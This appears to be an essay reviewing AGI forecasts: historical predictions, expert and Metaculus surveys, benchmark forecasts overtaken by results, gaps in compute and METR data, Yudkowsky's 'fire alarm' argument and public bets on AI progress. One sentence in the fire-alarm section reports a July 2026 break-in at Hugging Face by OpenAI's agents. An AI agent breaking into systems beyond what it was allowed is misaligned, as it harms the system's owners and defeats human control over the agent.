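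If Goertzel is right, low scores and high scores by narrow systems are both weak evidence of how far away general AI is. But the argument would excuse almost any project without results, and Goertzel was building a system of this kind himself. To make the argument testable, he would have to say in advance which components were missing and how much adding them would improve performance.

Language models are some evidence that the argument doesn't hold as a general rule. They were useful long before anyone considered them complete, and they improved on many tests as developers made them larger. The argument could still be right about what they lack. If a model that could keep learning from its work suddenly became much better at running projects and handling customers, that would look very much like synergy.

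### Costa's audit of the data

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones and became an audit of the available data. It is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it covers 62 selected systems up to August 2026.

Many forecasters expect AI to improve as developers use more computing power to train it. To estimate how much a given increase helps, they need to know how much computing power was used to train each system and how well that system performs. Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

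Few systems have both a compute estimate and a METR horizon, because different data are published about downloadable and closed systems. All 35 downloadable systems had compute estimates, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had horizons, but only eight had compute estimates. A forecaster can still fit a line to the seven systems that have both, but Costa points out that they are clustered in time and were not chosen to represent the rest.

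Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record, or 73%, came from METR's time-horizon programme. If METR's tasks suit language models unusually well, all 52 results will be wrong in the same direction. The percentage partly reflects how he chose his sample, since he looked for systems that let him relate compute to capability. He says it describes his record, not AI evaluation in general. More importantly, he could find no comparable long-running programme to check METR's results against.

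Changing the test can also change the apparent speed of progress. Costa compared seven systems that had results on both the old and new versions of METR's test, and found that one doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A horizon that doubled every 120 days on the old version would double about every 100 days on the new one, even though the systems were the same. With only seven systems, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39.

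He doesn't rule out forecasting, but he wants forecasters to state which version of a test they used, how they connected it to earlier versions, and how much of their evidence came from the same source. He estimates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch in METR's scale would require testing about 31 systems on both versions. Researchers have to make these comparisons before companies withdraw the older models.

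## What past milestones did to forecasts, and how the forecasts fared

Since the 1950s, researchers have used machines' latest achievements to predict when machines would match people at everything. Many of the predicted dates have passed, so we can check those forecasts.

### The forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. He had some reason for confidence. He, Newell and Shaw had recently written a program, Logic Theorist, that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the foundations of mathematics. Bolder forecasts followed, including three that Mitchell quotes:

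| Forecaster | Forecast | What programs could already do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do "any work that a man can do" within 20 years | Prove theorems in logic and solve puzzles | 1980 |
| Claude Shannon, 1961 | Something close to a science-fiction robot in 10 or 15 years | Improve at draughts with practice; Shannon's own mechanical mouse learned its way through a maze | 1976 |
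| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problems of creating AI "substantially solved" within a generation | Solve calculus, algebra and analogy problems, in programs by Minsky's students | About 1997 |

None of these predictions came true on time. A computer chess champion took 40 years instead of the predicted ten, and it could do no other work. The early successes were real, but the forecasters assumed that similar methods would succeed at other kinds of work just as quickly.

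The failure of the three forecasts is strong evidence against that inference but much weaker evidence about when general AI will arrive. Until someone builds it, every forecast whose deadline has passed will have been wrong, whether general AI is one year away or 300. The people who made the forecasts also knew one another's work and had seen the same programs, so their errors should be counted as closer to one error than three independent ones.

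In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 forecasts of human-level AI and found that more than a third predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Experts chose that range about as often as non-experts. A forecast of "about 20 years" may be based more on habit than on evidence, since a date that close excites people but hardly anyone will check the forecast when the date arrives.

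### What failed in the two AI winters

An AI winter is a period when funding and interest collapse after high hopes. The first came in the 1970s, when methods that had worked on small problems failed. Minsky and Papert had shown how little a single-layer perceptron could do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that programs that could solve toy problems broke down on real ones, where the number of possibilities exploded. A report for the US Department of Defense was just as negative, and both governments cut funding for AI.

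Funding returned in the early 1980s, mostly for expert systems. One of the most successful, XCON, worked out which parts a customer's computer order needed and saved Digital Equipment Corporation millions of dollars a year. Japan launched its "Fifth Generation" project to build computers around such methods, and the United States responded with its own programme. But expert systems needed thousands of handwritten rules and constant revision, and they failed in cases their authors hadn't foreseen. Neural networks of the time worked on simple examples but couldn't scale up to complex ones. By the end of the decade a second AI winter had begun. When Mitchell finished her PhD in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

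The computer scientist Drew McDermott had warned in 1984 that this might happen, and his warning was one of the more successful forecasts in the field's history. He was predicting how investors would react to disappointing products, and there was plenty of past experience to base that prediction on.

Before both AI winters, people took success in a limited setting as a sign that the method would work outside it. But those who took the failure of neural networks in the 1980s as proof of a dead end were also wrong, and the networks' later success makes it harder to draw a purely pessimistic lesson.

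### Legg's forecast for the mid-2020s

Shane Legg's 2008 forecast that human-level AI would arrive in the mid-2020s has fared much better, though how much better depends on the definition of AGI. If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right that the models of 2023 were the first AGI, it arrived slightly earlier than Legg forecast. On the ten-ability scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 was only 57% of the way to AGI in 2025.

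Legg himself does not seem to think his forecast has come true, since Inc. Russia reports that in late November 2026 he raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Even so, he has missed by very little so far, while Simon's 20-year forecast expired in 1980.

But Legg's forecast is a poor test of whether narrow success points to general AI. He has said he reasoned mainly from the growth of computing power and data, and in 2008 there were few impressive programs to extrapolate from. People also remember his forecast, out of the many made around the same time, because it turned out well.

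His latest revision came after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and several other results, and it multiplied his odds by about 1.9. If those results were his only reason, he must have considered them about twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2028 as if it isn't. That likelihood ratio is modest for such a famous theorem, but it makes sense for someone who already expected rapid progress.

Hunt (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* that in October Hassabis also shortened his earlier estimate of three to five years.

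### How the survey dates have moved

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions have stayed nearly the same, so the answers are fairly easy to compare. Respondents estimate when there will be a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results, including those of the latest survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026.

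| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Between 2016 and 2022, AlphaZero mastered three board games, AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes and GPT-3 came out, but researchers' forecast date for general AI barely changed. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, the date moved 12 years closer. This is roughly the response to expect if researchers consider specialised records weak evidence and a broad system strong evidence, but it could also mean that many of them had ignored language models until they could talk to one.

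The dates depend heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could fully automate every occupation, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the answer for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. This gap makes little sense, because machines that could do every task could do every occupation too. A five-year shift between surveys is small by comparison. Only 10% of the people invited in 2024 replied, and the 1,580 whose answers counted probably included too few from the leading companies, which now publish less.

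Other forecasters use different definitions, so their dates are not rival answers to one question.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
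| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | One system passes a demanding Turing test, gets 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns, does well on a school mathematics exam and learns a hard Atari game in under 100 hours of play | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system", July 2026 | One system passes a long, hostile Turing test, assembles a model car and does well on broad tests of knowledge and programming | October 2032 |

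The expert panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that the event would happen before 2100, and the 2050 date assumes that it will. On the same assumption, the experts put the 75% point at 2065. Without that assumption, rough interpolation puts the date with an even chance at about 2057. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, chose 2047.

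The question also asks when the panelists will agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when it arrives. Someone certain that AGI will arrive in 2035 might answer 2040 because she expects her colleagues to take five years to agree. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* drew criticism for a related confusion. The institute had to reword a result to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose a "rapid" scenario, which is different from giving that scenario a 23% chance.

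On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the predicted date for weakly general AI oddly moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, even though AI systems improved a great deal. One possible reason is that the question requires someone to show a single system doing four tasks under stated conditions. Language models could do some of those tasks long ago, so forecasters may be predicting how long it will take for someone to attempt the full demonstration.

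### How quickly reality overtook the benchmark forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts and other people's. His forecasts in the first two rows of this table were already higher than most.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 (Todd, August 2025) | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
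| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 (Todd, August 2025) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| A METR horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 (experts, April–May 2026) | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed |
| A machine solves a long-unsolved mathematics problem around 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
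| $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

The mathematics result was a collaboration, so a strict judge might not count it, but the survey's forecast of 2054 now looks far too late. It was odd even then, since respondents to the same survey expected machines to do every task better than people by 2042.

Longer-range views moved much less. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, about nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040. The scale put credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Over the same period, models exceeded forecasts for the end of 2026.

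### Sound discounting or failure to update

Forecasters can be badly wrong about a benchmark and still have good reason to keep their AGI date unchanged. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, written around 2023, argues that people discover how big some problems are only by solving parts of them. Self-driving cars had to stay in lane before their makers could learn about the difficulties caused by emergency crews, windblown rubbish and people who put traffic cones on the bonnet. The cars improved enormously, but the list of things they needed to handle also grew. On this view, when a model passes a hard exam, we mostly learn that the exam required less than we thought.

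Predictions about practical effects support this. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only one had come true, an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a tiny sample, but Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now. Test scores have exceeded forecasts more than practical effects have.

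One argument that forecasters failed to update is that most of them guessed too low on one test after another. A forecaster who discounts benchmarks properly should still overestimate benchmark scores about as often as underestimate them. Todd says he guessed too low because he expected the faster progress that began in 2024 to slow down again, and because he didn't appreciate how quickly a low score can rise. If a score of 2% doubles every six months, it reaches 64% in two and a half years. Someone who saw it go from 2% to 4% and expected two more points every six months would have predicted 12%.

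The argument from Second Thoughts is also out of date in one respect. Second Thoughts observed that models had mastered only tasks a new employee could do in the first five minutes, without backtracking. That was a fair description in 2023, but models now do programming jobs that take people hours.

When a benchmark forecast turns out wrong, forecasters should move their AGI dates too, though discounting the benchmark is a good reason to move them by less. If models reached a score three years early, either the test was easier than it looked or progress was faster than expected, and a forecaster who can't tell which should put some weight on both. Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys appear to have done something like this after ChatGPT. Forecasters who always conclude that the test was easy should by now expect models to pass the next hard test quickly too.

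*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record on AGI, whatever they know about AI systems. Checking who was right before therefore cannot settle whether general AI is already under way. Experts also disagree widely about nearer events. In a 2025 survey the paper cites, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%.

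### Whether researchers think current methods are enough

Forecast dates are weak evidence of whether present methods are on a path to general AI, so surveys that ask about methods are more useful here. *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really…* (Barfield, 2025) reports that more than three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey had 475 participants and accompanied a study by 24 experienced researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the researchers' concerns included long-term planning, continual learning and the lack of human-like memory for events.

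This warning deserves weight because it comes from people who know the methods well. But a respondent could think that scaling won't be enough and still expect AGI within five years, because developers also change their methods. A survey of academics will also include fewer researchers who are very optimistic about present techniques, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to Barfield, because those researchers are more likely to go and work for the companies. The companies, however, have a motive to sound optimistic, because they want to impress investors.

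The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers a similar question in October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the answers:

| AGI will arrive | Share | AGI needs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
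| It already has | 22.3% | A fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
| Within two years | 24.3% | Perhaps only current methods | 26.2% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | Only current methods | 19.4% |

Cybernews asked different people a different question, so the fall from three-quarters to about half may not reflect a change of mind. Even with a random sample of 103, a result of 52% could easily be off by ten points. About 68 of the 103 thought AGI either existed already or would within five years, and 54 thought it needed a breakthrough, so at least 19 must have said both. Some researchers evidently expect the breakthrough soon, so people who doubt current methods don't always think AGI is far off.

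### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In "There's No Fire Alarm for AGI" (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no advance sign will make people agree AGI is near. He started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who ignored it. People check whether others look worried while trying to look calm themselves. Fire alarms are often false and may be weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but they let everyone leave without embarrassment.

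Yudkowsky thought no event would serve as a fire alarm for AGI by getting people to agree that it was close. Even inventors can misjudge how close they are. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that flight was 50 years away, two years before they flew. Yudkowsky argued that researchers judge a problem by how hard it is with their current tools, while the people who eventually solve it will have better ones. He therefore expected most researchers to keep saying that AGI was far off until shortly before it arrived. He added that this didn't show AGI was close, because they would say the same thing if it really was far off.

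The disagreement in 2026 looks much as he expected. Some researchers believe AGI already exists, while the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects it in 2050. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026), an influential AI company employee compares the present to December 2019, when Covid was spreading but hardly anyone had noticed.

Some events have worked a little like alarms, however. ChatGPT moved the survey date by 12 years, and Pariser thought the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 had alarmed people well outside the industry. Neither brought agreement, so Yudkowsky can say neither was a fire alarm. His claim is hard to test before AGI arrives, though it would be wrong if some result persuaded nearly everyone before then.

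### Results named in advance

If no public alarm is coming, people can decide for themselves what would change their minds, and write it down. Yudkowsky describes asking a panel of experts, who had just said AGI was decades away, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, one of them chose a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can resolve only by knowing something about the world. Programs were then scoring 50% or 60%. A language model reached 90% in 2019, about when the two years ran out.

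The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT a D on one of his midterm exams in January 2023 and bet that no AI would get an A on five out of six of his exams before 2029. About two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm, and Caplan had to accept that he had misjudged something.

Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky did better still by stating probabilities. In 2022 Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at at least 16%. Both already knew that a gold medal would favour Yudkowsky's view of AI progress over Christiano's by about two to one, so they didn't need to argue in July 2025 about what it meant.

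A forecast is hard to score if it doesn't define what it predicts. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that Benaich grades his predictions each year, and that he scored two of his previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Without a definition, he will have to decide what he meant by AGI after he knows what happened.

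Marcus made a more specific forecast in 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that by 2029 AI would manage fewer than three of five tasks. These included following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk didn't take the bet. Marcus's prediction about proofs already looks much less safe, now that models write enormous proofs in Lean.

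Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage on ten tasks runs until the end of 2027. If AI can do at least eight of them by then, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000, so he would need a 91% chance of winning to break even. The tasks range from understanding a new film to making Nobel-level discoveries, so eight successes would be impressive. However, the terms require only that AI systems exist that can do the tasks, so Brundage could win with eight specialized systems and no general one.
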